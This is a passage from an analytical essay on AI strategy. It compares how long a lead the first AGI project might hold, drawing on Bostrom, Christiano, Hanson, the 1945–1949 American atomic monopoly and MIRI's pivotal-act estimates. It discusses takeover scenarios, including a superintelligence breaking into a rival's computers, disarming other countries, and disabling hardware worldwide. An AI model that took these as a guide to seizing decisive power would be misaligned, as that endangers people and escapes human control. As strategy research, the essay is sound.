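The crossover comes when the first part is greater than the other two combined. Before that, the project's own staff might be doing most of the work, and a rival would not automatically benefit from that work. Bostrom cites the Manhattan Project as one that had gathered a very large share of the world's relevant talent. He adds that a project usually has only a small share but may still do most of the work on its own system, since outsiders are working on other things.

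Grace's objection is therefore strongest for a project that depends on public research and commercial hardware. If outsiders supply nine-tenths of the improvement and a rival can use all of what they supply, the leader can widen the gap only with the remaining tenth. The objection is much weaker for a secret project that does nearly everything itself. It doesn't apply to either kind of project after the crossover, when Bostrom expected the gap to open.

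### The leader against the whole world

Bostrom's lags are the gaps between a leader and one rival, but Christiano, in a guest contribution to the same reading-group post, compared the leader with the rest of the world. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a coalition in wartime. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. It will also normally sell its technology, because a technology earns more when more people use it. Even in war, when selling might help an enemy, he expected alliances to share technology until only a few blocs were left.

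One example in Bostrom's race table is Britain's first intercontinental missile, the Polaris, which it bought from the United States in the 1960s. Britain could buy the missile because it was an ally, whereas the Soviet Union had to develop its own.

Christiano suggested that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold gain, which is a rough comparison of the team's size with that of the world economy. A gain of that size would bring the team to about 10 trillion dollars, or an eighth of 2014 world output, which was roughly 80 trillion.

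A 10,000-fold gain takes a little over thirteen doublings. A team with a four-month lead would have to double its productivity about every nine days to achieve that gain before losing its lead, and a team with a 49-month lead would have to double it every 3.7 months. Even these rates assume that the rest of the world makes no progress in the meantime. Bostrom's range of a few months to a few years therefore cannot show that a lead would be decisive without a growth rate.

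The size of the multiple depends heavily on the starting budget. A programme that already spent 100 billion dollars would need only a 100-fold gain to reach the same ten trillion, which is fewer than seven doublings. Christiano's argument is therefore much stronger against a small team in a basement than against a large national programme, and Bostrom left open which of these would succeed. The argument also assumes that a project must outproduce the world to dominate it, which one of Grace's commenters disputed.

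Hanson replied to Bostrom on Overcoming Bias in 2014. He did not dispute the lags, which he took to be Bostrom's reason for thinking that only the first project would matter. He objected that a project can't outgrow the world unless it innovates faster than the world does, however early it starts. He thought of intelligence as many separate skills, each of which needs its own well-made software. Improving thousands of these seemed to him far more work than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could do. He thought better software might speed up software development, but that this would help outsiders almost as much as the project.

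He compared the idea to what someone in the year 1000 might imagine if they knew that industry was coming and that it involved iron and coal. They might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry by himself and waves it about in the town square. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

Hanson and Bostrom disagree about whether AGI depends mostly on a few general insights or on thousands of separate improvements. One project could have the key insights when others don't, but it is unlikely to be first to make all of the improvements if thousands are needed. Hanson's evidence for many improvements was that in nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice of overall design make a huge difference. That is a fair description of AI up to the early 1990s, when he left the field, but it is weak evidence about all later methods. He made an exception for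 brain emulations, where he could see how a sudden gain might happen, because an emulation that almost works is of little use.

Grace thought that many people who rejected the idea of a single winner did so because they doubted that takeoff would be as fast as Bostrom had argued in the previous chapter. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 post, calls his case for that speed circular. Bostrom argued, for example, that an AI might lack a single key component, and that its ability would jump once that component improved. The post objects that this does not show how fast anyone would improve the component. Bostrom also relied on hardware overhang, the idea that there might already be far more computing power than a new method needs. The post replies that researchers with a promising system would already be using all the hardware they could get.

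The charge of circularity is a little unfair, since Bostrom was mostly describing ways a takeoff could be fast. But he also concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, and a list of possibilities can't support that conclusion on its own.

The post's more useful objection concerns what happens after a takeoff. A superintelligence would still have to run physical experiments, build factories and find energy, which the post estimates would take years or even decades. In the earlier example of a one-week takeoff with a three-month lead, the leader is superintelligent for twelve weeks before its rival's takeoff begins, and the rival is superintelligent a week later. If the leader needs two years to build anything decisive, its rival will be superintelligent long before then. The leader might still be ahead, and it might have used the twelve weeks to break into its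 rival's computers. Even so, the lead has to cover both the takeoff and the time needed to act.

One commenter on the post argued that the time to act could be only days if a superintelligence designed microscopic machines that copied themselves about every hundred seconds. Nobody has built such machines, so the dispute depends on how much a superintelligence could invent without trial and error.

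### From an advantage to its use

A decisive lead might also go unused. Grace distinguished how capable an AI is from who controls it. If a company sells copies of its AI to thousands of customers, the AI might do more than all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different customers would control the copies. She thought the circumstances would usually make it obvious whether to sell or hoard the technology, and that the inventor of writing, for example, would have been foolish to keep it secret in the hope of seizing power.

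Bostrom thought most of the reasons a human organisation might hold back would be weaker for a superintelligent AI. It might have no fear of risk, and it would face no internal plots. Better technology would also make domination easier and less destructive. A country would be more tempted to disarm every other country if it could do so safely at the press of a button, without killing anyone, than if it had to fight a nuclear war. As a real case of a state that may have had a decisive advantage and did not use it to rule the world, Bostrom gave the United States, which was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months, the longest lead among the early entries in his table.

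## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. The records of those years are now mostly open, and they are the best available evidence of how a government behaves when it has a long lead in a technology it thinks could decide a war.

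### What the United States had

The government kept the size of its arsenal secret even from most of its own officials. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law governing atomic energy, complained that only a few people knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes his speech. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's table in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard collection of American historical statistics, gives higher numbers.

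| Year | Bombs, official figure | Total explosive power, official figure | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 kilotons | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 kilotons | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 kilotons | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 kilotons | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 kilotons | 235 |

The official series is probably the better guide, since it comes from the department that built the weapons. In both series, most of the growth came in the last two years of the monopoly. Even the low official numbers may overstate the early arsenal. In the spring of 1947 the country probably had parts for about seven bombs, and none had been assembled. A month after the attack on Nagasaki, Army Air Forces planners had asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. By the official figures, the arsenal did not reach 123 until 1949.

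A kiloton is the explosive power of a thousand tons of TNT. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts the yield of the Hiroshima bomb at about 13 kilotons and that of the Nagasaki bomb at about 21. *U.S. Deployed Nuclear/Thermonuclear Weapons* (2024) lists 21 kilotons for the Mark 3, the production version of the Nagasaki bomb, and between 1 and 31 for the Mark 4, the first model built on an assembly line. The official totals average 20 to 25 kilotons per bomb, which is enough to destroy a city but far less than the yield of the hydrogen bombs of the 1950s.

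Each bomb weighed nearly five tonnes, and at first only the B-29, which carried a single bomb, could deliver one. The B-29 that bombed Hiroshima flew about 2,500 kilometres each way from the Pacific island of Tinian. Moscow is about the same distance from eastern England, but the factories of the Urals are much farther away, and no airfield in the mainland United States was close enough. The B-36, which could attack from North America, began to enter service only in 1948. In an April 1950 briefing, Strategic Air Command (1950) still planned to move its bombers through staging bases in Labrador and the Azores to eight airfields in Britain by the fifth day. The United States could therefore use its monopoly only if Britain agreed to lend its airfields and could hold on to them.

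### Why the Soviet Union needed four years

The Soviet programme was tiny while the American one was at its height. In 1943 the Soviet programme had about twenty scientists and thirty support staff. Stalin gave it the highest priority after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet test came four years later. The Americans had taken a little under three years from committing fully, in September 1942, to the Trinity test. Most of the lag came from the Soviet Union's late start, since both countries needed several years to build reactors and chemical plants, and the Soviet Union began building in earnest only after the Americans had finished.

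Ord compares a government deciding whether to fund a bomb programme before 1945 to a bidder in an auction where everyone must pay, even the losers. It might spend a fortune, find that it had not spent enough, and have nothing to show for it. Hiroshima removed that risk by showing that a bomb would work, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme at once.

Soviet scientists learned how to build the bomb from spies. In March 1943 they learned from their agents that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and would produce plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. By 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the programme, was reading about 3,000 pages of documents. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that this intelligence saved the Soviet Union one to two years, so without spies the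 monopoly might have lasted five or six years.

The Americans gave some information away themselves. Three days after Nagasaki they published the Smyth Report, a long official account of the bomb project, partly to settle which facts scientists could discuss in public. The first version accidentally mentioned that some by-products of a reactor can stop its chain reaction. Censors cut the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions and concluded from the deletion that the problem was important.

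A shortage of uranium held the Soviet programme back. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium, and in 1943 the Soviet Union had a couple of tonnes. Kurchatov thought the uranium the Soviet Union captured in Germany brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. The shortage could not last, because low-grade ore is common and a determined government can use it.

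At the time, almost everyone was surprised by how soon the Soviets built the bomb. A later study by RAND, the research organisation that advised the US Air Force, concluded that Americans should perhaps have been surprised that it "took them so long". Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* quoted the study with approval.

### How long Americans expected to be alone

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected first Soviet bomb |
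|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the American project | After the war | In twenty years |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | 1940s | Mid- to late 1950s |
| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| CIA | December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | The same as in July 1948 |

The first two forecasts come from *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. According to the post, many scientists predicted 1952, some predicted 1970, and the Air Force came closest. The CIA forecasts come from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). The agency issued the last of them five days before the Soviet test.

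In July 1948 the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* put the most probable date of a Soviet bomb five years away, but the American monopoly ended fourteen months later. The paper called mid-1950 the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was even "remotely possible". The CIA's forecasts became less accurate as its analysts learned more. The early end of their first range, given in 1946, was only a few months off, but later forecasts moved steadily towards 1953.

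Steury gives two main reasons. The analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed too little good uranium in the Soviet Union, and they based the Soviet timetable on the American project, even though the Soviets had spies, German scientists and proof that a bomb was possible. They also had contrary evidence. From early 1947 an informant reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tonnes of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States produced three to five tonnes a year. The only use for that much calcium was making uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tonnes of metal a month. The analysts rejected this figure because it did not fit their estimate of the ore.

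The United States did not immediately know that its monopoly had ended. On 9 September 1949, eleven days after the Soviet test, the head of the CIA told President Truman about unusual radioactivity over the northern Pacific (Burr 2019). Truman announced the news two weeks later. The Soviet news agency replied that the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had said in November 1947 that the bomb was no longer a secret. *Grave Doubts Held*, a newspaper report from that month, records his claim. American officials had therefore heard a misleading claim that their lead was over almost two years before it ended, and had then expected the lead to last years longer than it did.

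### Why the monopoly did not become domination

In May 1949 a committee of six officers, two each from the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, told the Joint Chiefs of Staff what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union could achieve. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, studied a plan to strike seventy cities in about thirty days. They assumed that every bomb would reach its target, since other officers were studying whether the bombers could get through. On that generous assumption they expected the attack to:

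- cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently
- kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million
- leave the Soviet army still able to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East
- fail, by itself, to make the Soviet Union surrender.

Harmon and colleagues thought that atomic bombing would make most Soviet people more willing to fight. This is plausible, because the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people between 1941 and 1945 and had still won. They nevertheless wanted the bomb used early in any war, because it was the only quick way to do serious damage and would greatly help the armies that had to do the rest. The armed services were competing for money, and a committee with members from all three was unlikely to conclude that bombers could win alone. But the Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the committee's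 findings, though they called the psychological ones informed opinion on a controversial subject.

The Soviet army gave Stalin something to threaten in return. The intelligence estimate behind the report considered a war in which Soviet forces overran Western Europe, Scandinavia and most of the Middle East in about ninety days. It listed Britain, where the American bombers would be based, among the early Soviet targets. The estimate had to leave out the effect of atomic attacks, because nobody had told the intelligence officers how large the attacks would be. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. It could have destroyed Soviet cities, but it had no army that could occupy the country afterwards.

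A few prominent people wanted the United States to use its monopoly. John von Neumann, the mathematician who had helped to design the plutonium bomb, expected the Soviet Union to build an arsenal and thought war would then be inevitable. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* quotes a biographical passage in which he recommends a strike on Moscow and says, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued for threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control.

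Neither the threat nor the attack became policy. A first strike would have meant killing millions of people in a country that had been an ally until 1945 and had not attacked the United States. Von Neumann's case depended on his prediction of war, which turned out to be wrong. Another commenter points out that the absence of war does not quite settle whether he was right. If the Cold War had a 90 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear war and the world was lucky to avoid it, an early strike might have saved lives, but if deterrence made such a war unlikely, his advice was monstrous. Nobody knows the odds. The forecasts would have weakened his case in Washington, since an official who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had no reason to hurry.

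The American government offered to give up its lead in exchange for a lasting settlement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control uranium mines and all dangerous atomic work, inspect every country, and punish violations, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed that the Americans destroy their bombs first and that the countries discuss inspection later. The plan got ten votes in the UN's atomic energy commission in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but was never adopted.

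The Soviet Union had understandable reasons to refuse. It and its allies were a minority in the United Nations, so without a veto they could expect to lose any dispute about violations. It would also have had to stop its own work and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and would afterwards have been the country that had never built one. The American lead made the offer possible but also made it look like a trap. The physicist Niels Bohr had wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, and Ord reports that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt but not Churchill. Ord thinks little would have been lost by trying, since Soviet spies already had the information, though he is unsure that it would have prevented the Cold War.

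### Whether four years were enough

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano used the case to test how abruptly a new technology can change the balance of power. He estimated that atomic bombs were no cheaper than ordinary explosives of the same power during the war and for several years after, but that by 1950, when there were more than a hundred of them, they were about ten times cheaper than firebombing as a way of killing people, even counting the cost of inventing them. He guessed that a four-year lead was decisive and that a two-year lead would not have been, and asked readers who knew the history to correct him.

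The stockpile figures broadly fit his guess. Two years after Trinity the United States had about thirteen bombs. By the end of 1949 it had 170, with sixteen times the total explosive power of the earlier stockpile. It is much less clear whether the later arsenal was decisive. One reply said that the United States could not have used its monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union even after four years, because it had too few bombs and its slow bombers would have met jet fighters. A second reply said that the advantage was real, but that nobody at the time could have known it was decisive, and a clearly decisive one would have taken ten years. It added that the Soviet Union had spread its atomic sites across secret locations that bombers could not reliably destroy.

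The best reply to the critics was that the United States needed only to make the Soviet government surrender, as Japan's had, rather than flatten the country. A dozen well-maintained bombs on Moscow and the main war factories might have been enough. The arsenal was also small because the Americans had stopped hurrying to build it. In August 1945 the bomb project expected to produce about three bombs a month. At that rate the United States would have had around seventy by the summer of 1947, more than five times as many as it did.

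This is a fair point about numbers, but Japan is a poor comparison. By August 1945 it had lost its navy and most of its merchant fleet, American bombers had burned its major cities, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had the strongest army in Europe in 1948. Harmon and colleagues expected that strikes on seventy cities would not force a surrender, so strikes on a dozen seem unlikely to have done so.

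Part of the disagreement is over what "decisive" means, since winning a war, stopping the Soviet bomb and ruling the world are different aims. The United States might well have won a long war. To stop the Soviet bomb, it would have had to find and destroy the sites, and the CIA did not know about the uranium mines in the Urals at the time. One commenter doubted that the United States could then have stopped every other country from getting a bomb. His example was Israel, which by his account had a bomb in 1966, two years before the CIA said that it might start a programme. Bostrom used "decisive" to mean enough power to rule the world, and counted the monopoly as a possible case of a country having that power and not using it. Pimpale's test also requires political will, and by that test the monopoly was not a decisive advantage.

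Harmon's figures make Bostrom's reading doubtful for most of the period. Bostrom's broader point still holds, because the US government made no serious attempt to find out what it could achieve by threats alone. The gap in weapons was far wider after 1949 than during the monopoly, and the United States did not use that advantage either. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on an Indian disarmament group's website, gives the United States 369 weapons to the Soviet Union's 5 in 1950, and 1,436 to 120 in 1953. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, concludes that American technical superiority "could never be sustained or taken advantage of".

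### What carries over to AGI

The forecasting errors will probably recur with AGI. A project will have to estimate its lead from partial evidence about secret work, and the atomic case shows that experts can overestimate such a lead by years. A successful demonstration should also draw rivals to follow, as it did with the bomb. Institutions may also be slow to use a new capability. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview, attributes American restraint in the 1940s to ethical and political limits, and adds that armed forces take much longer to adopt a breakthrough than engineers take to make it.

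The clearest difference between the atomic monopoly and a lead in AGI is production. As one of Christiano's critics noted, the United States invented the bomb in 1945 but could not mass-produce it until about 1950, whereas anyone who has a working program can copy it almost at once. With enough computers to run the copies, an AGI's owners could skip the stage at which the American monopoly was worth little. A bomb also can't help design the next bomb, so the atomic lead lacked the feedback that could widen even a small lead in AI, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the policy institute IAPS. A two-year lead might therefore be worth far more to an AGI project than a four-year lead was to the United States. But the leader's rivals may be better armed. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, points out that Russia and the United States can already destroy any attacker,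 which the Soviet Union could not do in 1949.

Using an AGI lead could also be easier to justify morally. American leaders could use their atomic monopoly only by burning cities, whereas an AGI might allow the bloodless disarmament that Bostrom imagined.

Ord expects an AI project's key ideas to reach its rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough, even with security like that of Los Alamos. He bases this on the Soviet spying, but accepts that the spies may have been unusually successful because many educated people then sympathised with communism. The atomic monopoly lasted for years after the leaks because a country with the plans still had to find uranium and build plants. A rival AI developer that already owned large data centres would have much less left to build. Ord therefore thinks a project that put off safety research until it was close to AGI would have almost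 no lead in which to do it.

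## MIRI's estimates of the time before a second project reaches AGI

Ord's worry that a short lead might not leave enough time for safety research was already central to MIRI's thinking in 2017. Yudkowsky had changed his mind about what a lead was worth. In his 2008 examples, a lead of a day or less could let one project pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but by 2021 he thought two years would probably be too short.

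The difference comes from how the leader uses its lead. In the 2008 examples, the leader lets its emulations improve themselves as fast as they can. In MIRI's later writing, the leader cannot yet trust its own system, so it keeps the system weak while it works on safety. During that time the leader gains little from acceleration, and a rival that skips the safety work can take its own system straight to full power.

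MIRI never published a methodical forecast of the first project's lead. Its figures come from a reference page, a fictional dialogue, a checklist, an online chat and an essay, and they measure different things.

### The figures and what they measure

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computers. One takes every possible shortcut. The other hurries where it can, but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent. He claimed the careful project would normally take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. The page appeared in February 2017 on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety.

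Yudkowsky repeats the figure nine months later in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a fictional conversation. Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. She asks Coral, a computer security expert, whether making the drones secure would really take much longer. Coral estimates 50 per cent or two years longer and calls this a "very, very optimistic lower bound". The repetition adds no evidence, since both estimates come from Yudkowsky.

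Other estimates concern how long a lead a project ought to have. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is a checklist that Yudkowsky wrote in November 2017 for an AI researcher who wanted to know what a good AGI project would look like. Such a project would need a lead of more than a year over less cautious competitors, and he rated a two-year lead "adequate". He did not predict that any project would meet these requirements, but he thought DeepMind, the London AI company, was the obvious candidate for the two-year lead. He blamed Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI in 2015, for spoiling that lead by starting an arms race and a fashion for openness.

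In the checklist, Yudkowsky also expected the leading project to spend at least one year of its lead with an AGI that it could not yet trust with even the smallest useful act, although someone could remove the safeguards and destroy the world with it. As an extreme case, he imagined a single global project that could take ten extra years over safety, but he called this unrealistic.

MIRI's best-known figure comes from *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a September 2021 chat published online that November. Someone asked whether Yudkowsky was gloomy mainly for technical or social reasons. He answered that even a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". He was typing his replies live and gave no reason for those numbers.

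When a participant pressed him to be more specific, he said that if AGI came in anything like the world of 2021, he expected DeepMind to build it first. He expected someone else to have it a year later, unless a government stole the code and ran it sooner. After about two years, he expected it to begin reaching Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists and many intelligence agencies.

Other remarks in the chat suggest why he gave both three months and two years. He said that if a project published its work until the last few months, others would already have almost everything they needed, and someone could build AGI with three more months of work. He gave two years for a project that had kept its technology from spreading. On this reading, the range reflects differences in how well the leader keeps its work secret more than uncertainty about a typical leader.

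In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In it he wrote that two years after the leading actor gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too.

| Written | Figure | What it measures | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 50 per cent or two years, whichever is less | Extra time a careful project needs | Estimate of a minimum |
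| November 2017 | More than one year, ideally two | Lead a good project should have | Requirement |
| November 2017 | At least one year | Time the leader spends with an AGI it cannot yet use safely | Forecast |
| September 2021 | Three months or two years | Time until someone else builds an unsafe AGI | Passing remark |
| September 2021 | One year, then wide spread within two | Gap between DeepMind and others | Forecast, if the world stays much as it was |
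| June 2022 | Two years | Time until five more actors can destroy the world | Forecast |

Arbital's reference page *Pivotal act*, from which the LessWrong entry derives, gives no length for the lead. It describes the default situation as an "equal-speed arms race" between the researchers and everyone else, which amounts to assuming almost no lead.

Yudkowsky forecast the lead itself only in 2021 and 2022, in one chat and one essay. His range looks similar to Bostrom's, a few months to a few years, and two years is close to the 26-month average lead in Bostrom's six races. The two estimates are not independent, though.

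### Why safety should take extra time

Yudkowsky defended the figure of 50 per cent mainly by comparison with other fields. Most of a rocket's cost goes into making sure it doesn't explode. NASA has written almost bug-free software for some projects, at about a hundred times the usual cost per line. Surgeons probably take at least 50 per cent longer to operate on people than they would to do equally difficult work on plants if it were acceptable for one plant in ten to die.

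He expected a careful AGI project to face similar delays. It would have to build tools for looking inside the system and could not run the system on rented computers. Its staff would have to approve the system's major steps, which would limit it to human speed. When the system did something strange, they would stop to find out why, while a careless team would try patches until it seemed to work again. He warned that people underestimate such delays, and cited an experiment in which students gave the same completion dates for their best case as for their average case.

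In MIRI's dialogue, Amber suggests that careful engineers might work so cleanly that they finish first. Coral replies that if everyone has the same tools, anyone who finds a quick way to work carefully has also found a quicker way to work carelessly. This is a good argument that care takes extra time, but it doesn't establish how much. The comparisons don't settle the amount either. NASA's hundredfold figure measures cost, and a rich project might cover some of that by hiring more people instead of taking longer.

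The estimate could be too high if careless companies have to do much of the same work. An anonymous participant in the 2021 discussion argued that an AI would need deep corrections to its behaviour before people found it useful for complex problems. Yudkowsky replied that corrections made while a system is weak would probably fail once it was far more capable. The developers could not retrain it after its first dangerous mistake, because that mistake might kill them. If he is right, the careful project has to solve a problem that its customers would not notice in time.

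The estimate could also be far too low. Another participant proposed using AI only for tasks whose results people could check, and building up slowly from there. Yudkowsky guessed that China would end the world with code stolen from DeepMind "50 years of natural R&D time" before this approach could match a system built the easy way. This remark was also offhand, but it shows that the 50 per cent applies only to a project in a hurry.

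### Fitting the safety work and the act inside the lead

In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) explained how it thought the arrival of AGI could go well. It started from a good long-term future and worked backwards through what would have to happen first. In chronological order, the main steps are:

1. A project with good security, trustworthy leaders and a large enough lead builds an AGI whose workings it understands.
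2. The project makes the AGI safe enough for a small set of science and engineering tasks, and gives it no more ability than those tasks need.
3. The AGI helps the project to develop a technology that ends the period in which someone's AGI could destroy the world.
4. People then take as long as they need to decide what kind of future they want.

In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, MIRI later explained that some readers had mistaken this list for its own plan. MIRI was not trying to build AGI. The list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well.

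The lead has to cover the second and third steps. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky set a low standard for "safe enough", asking only for a significant chance that at least one person would survive the use of an AGI powerful enough for a pivotal act.

Let *T* be the time that a corner-cutting project would need to build AGI, *E* the extra time for safety, *A* the time needed to carry out the pivotal act, and *L* the lead. The leader acts before a careless rival finishes only if

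*E* + *A* < *L*

Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that safety work would lengthen an AGI project by at least half or 24 months, whichever is less. A project that would take three years without that work would therefore take at least 54 months with it. An equally able rival that skipped the work would finish first if it started less than 18 months after the careful project.

| | Rival starts 24 months later | Rival starts 3 months later |
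|---|---|---|
| Leader could have had a careless AGI | Month 36 | Month 36 |
| Rival has a careless AGI | Month 60 | Month 39 |
| Leader has an AGI that is safe enough | Month 54 | Month 54 |
| Time left for the act | 6 months | None, because the leader is 15 months late |

With a two-year lead, the plan works if the act takes less than six months. A three-month lead would be long enough for the safety work alone only if a careless team could build the AGI in less than six months.

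If a careless team would need four years or more to build AGI, the extra time for safety work reaches its cap of 24 months and uses up even a two-year lead, leaving no time for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky gave the 24 months as part of a minimum estimate of that extra time, and two years was the longer of the two leads he mentioned. His figures therefore leave room for a pivotal act only if the project is fairly short, the lead is near the top of his range and the safety work goes about as well as it can.

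The leader is also in danger throughout the extra time, because from month 36 to month 54 it, or anyone who stole its work, could build a powerful AGI by taking less care. This is why Yudkowsky wanted a good project to keep its code from even major governments. He guessed that if the key ideas leaked, a rival could build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour. If the time fell in the same proportion, a three-year project would take less than four months. Time usually falls less than labour does, but a leak could plausibly cut a two-year lead to a few months.

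Secrecy would have to begin long before the AGI was finished. In the chat, Yudkowsky described how researchers give away their lead in stages, by announcing a result, then publishing the paper, the code, and finally the trained model. He doubted that a company could keep a secret that 150 of its people knew, since some of them would tell outsiders over a beer. A commenter on the checklist added that researchers could resign and start a competing company with what they had learned.

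The project could also do more of the safety work before its lead began. MIRI thought most AGI designs could not be made safe afterwards without "long, multi-year delays". Delays that long would use up a two-year lead before the project attempted the act. MIRI's research was meant to help developers choose designs they could understand from the start, so that less work would remain at the end.

### Why the window closes even if the leaders cooperate

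If the two or three leading projects agreed to wait for one another, they would no longer have to race. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that such an agreement would postpone the deadline but not remove it, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped. He reasoned that AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods, so over time someone with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power would become able to build AGI.

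Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the first AGI costs 10 billion dollars to build and the cost halves every year. After five years it costs about 310 million dollars, which many companies and most governments could afford. After ten years it costs less than 10 million. Now suppose that each actor who can build AGI has a 90 per cent chance of handling it safely. The chance that everyone does so is:

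- 73 per cent with three actors
- 35 per cent with ten
- 4 per cent with thirty.

The calculation assumes each actor chooses independently, which is too pessimistic if governments can pressure one another. It still shows why trust among the leaders solves only part of the problem.

Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful about the leaders because he thought some of the senior people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world. But he expected trouble from whoever came next, because he thought that if three groups kept their systems weak, a fourth would not. In one of his examples, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all steal the code. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France passes it to three French companies.

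A participant in the chat objected that nobody wants an unaligned AGI, so the leaders might satisfy other developers by sharing the benefits of a safe one. Yudkowsky replied that many developers would be eager to build a dangerous system because they would find it exciting or profitable and would not expect it to destroy the world.

The leaders might instead use their own AGI to defend everyone against later ones, since they would have had years to strengthen their systems by the time a weak actor could build AGI. Yudkowsky did not expect this to work, because a leader that had kept its AGI limited for safety would lose to an unrestrained superintelligence. He argued for a pivotal act because the leader would have to stop anyone from creating such a superintelligence, which would mean watching every other AGI project very closely.

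It also explains why Yudkowsky saw little value in delay alone. When a participant suggested stirring up public fear of AI research, he asked what a delay of three months or two years would be for, "if we all die at the end". Another participant thought he was underestimating the effect of fear, because public opposition had probably slowed the genetic modification of humans by much more than three months. Yudkowsky worried that governments would use the fear to justify building their own AGI first, which would add a competitor.

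### Whether planning such an act shortens the lead

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objected that supporters of pivotal acts were ignoring the effects of intending to carry one out. He argued that a company cannot secretly acquire the means to shut down every rival, because it has to hire people and build the project first, and other laboratories and governments will be frightened when they understand what it is for.

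Their fear could reduce the lead. Rivals might spend more, take less care, or try harder to steal the leader's work, and a government might take over the project. In the three-year example above, rivals would need to speed up by only six months to leave the leader no time to act.

Critch preferred to involve legitimate authorities. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising systems that it can show to influential outsiders who doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help create a way to shut down AI projects in an emergency. One of his ideas was for humanity to develop ways to disable computer hardware quickly over a wide area, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic weapons.

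The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone but had not compared them to the problems of persuading the world's governments. He thought a project that aimed to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for how others would react. His evidence was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous to study them. Governments had not banned it, even though the danger is easy to understand and far less money is at stake than in AI. Yudkowsky agreed, and told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned before trying anything harder.

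Wentworth's example is a good reason to doubt that governments will act, but he didn't support his orders of magnitude with a calculation. He later conceded that he should lose some credit for the prediction, because governments had moved at least slightly closer to restricting AI over the following year.

Another commenter doubted that a company's intentions would matter much to its rivals, because they already had overwhelming reasons to race. This is plausible for AI companies, which compete for money and prestige whatever their competitors plan, but less so for governments. A private plan to disable everyone else's computers would give governments a strong reason to use powers they seldom use against companies, such as nationalisation and sabotage.

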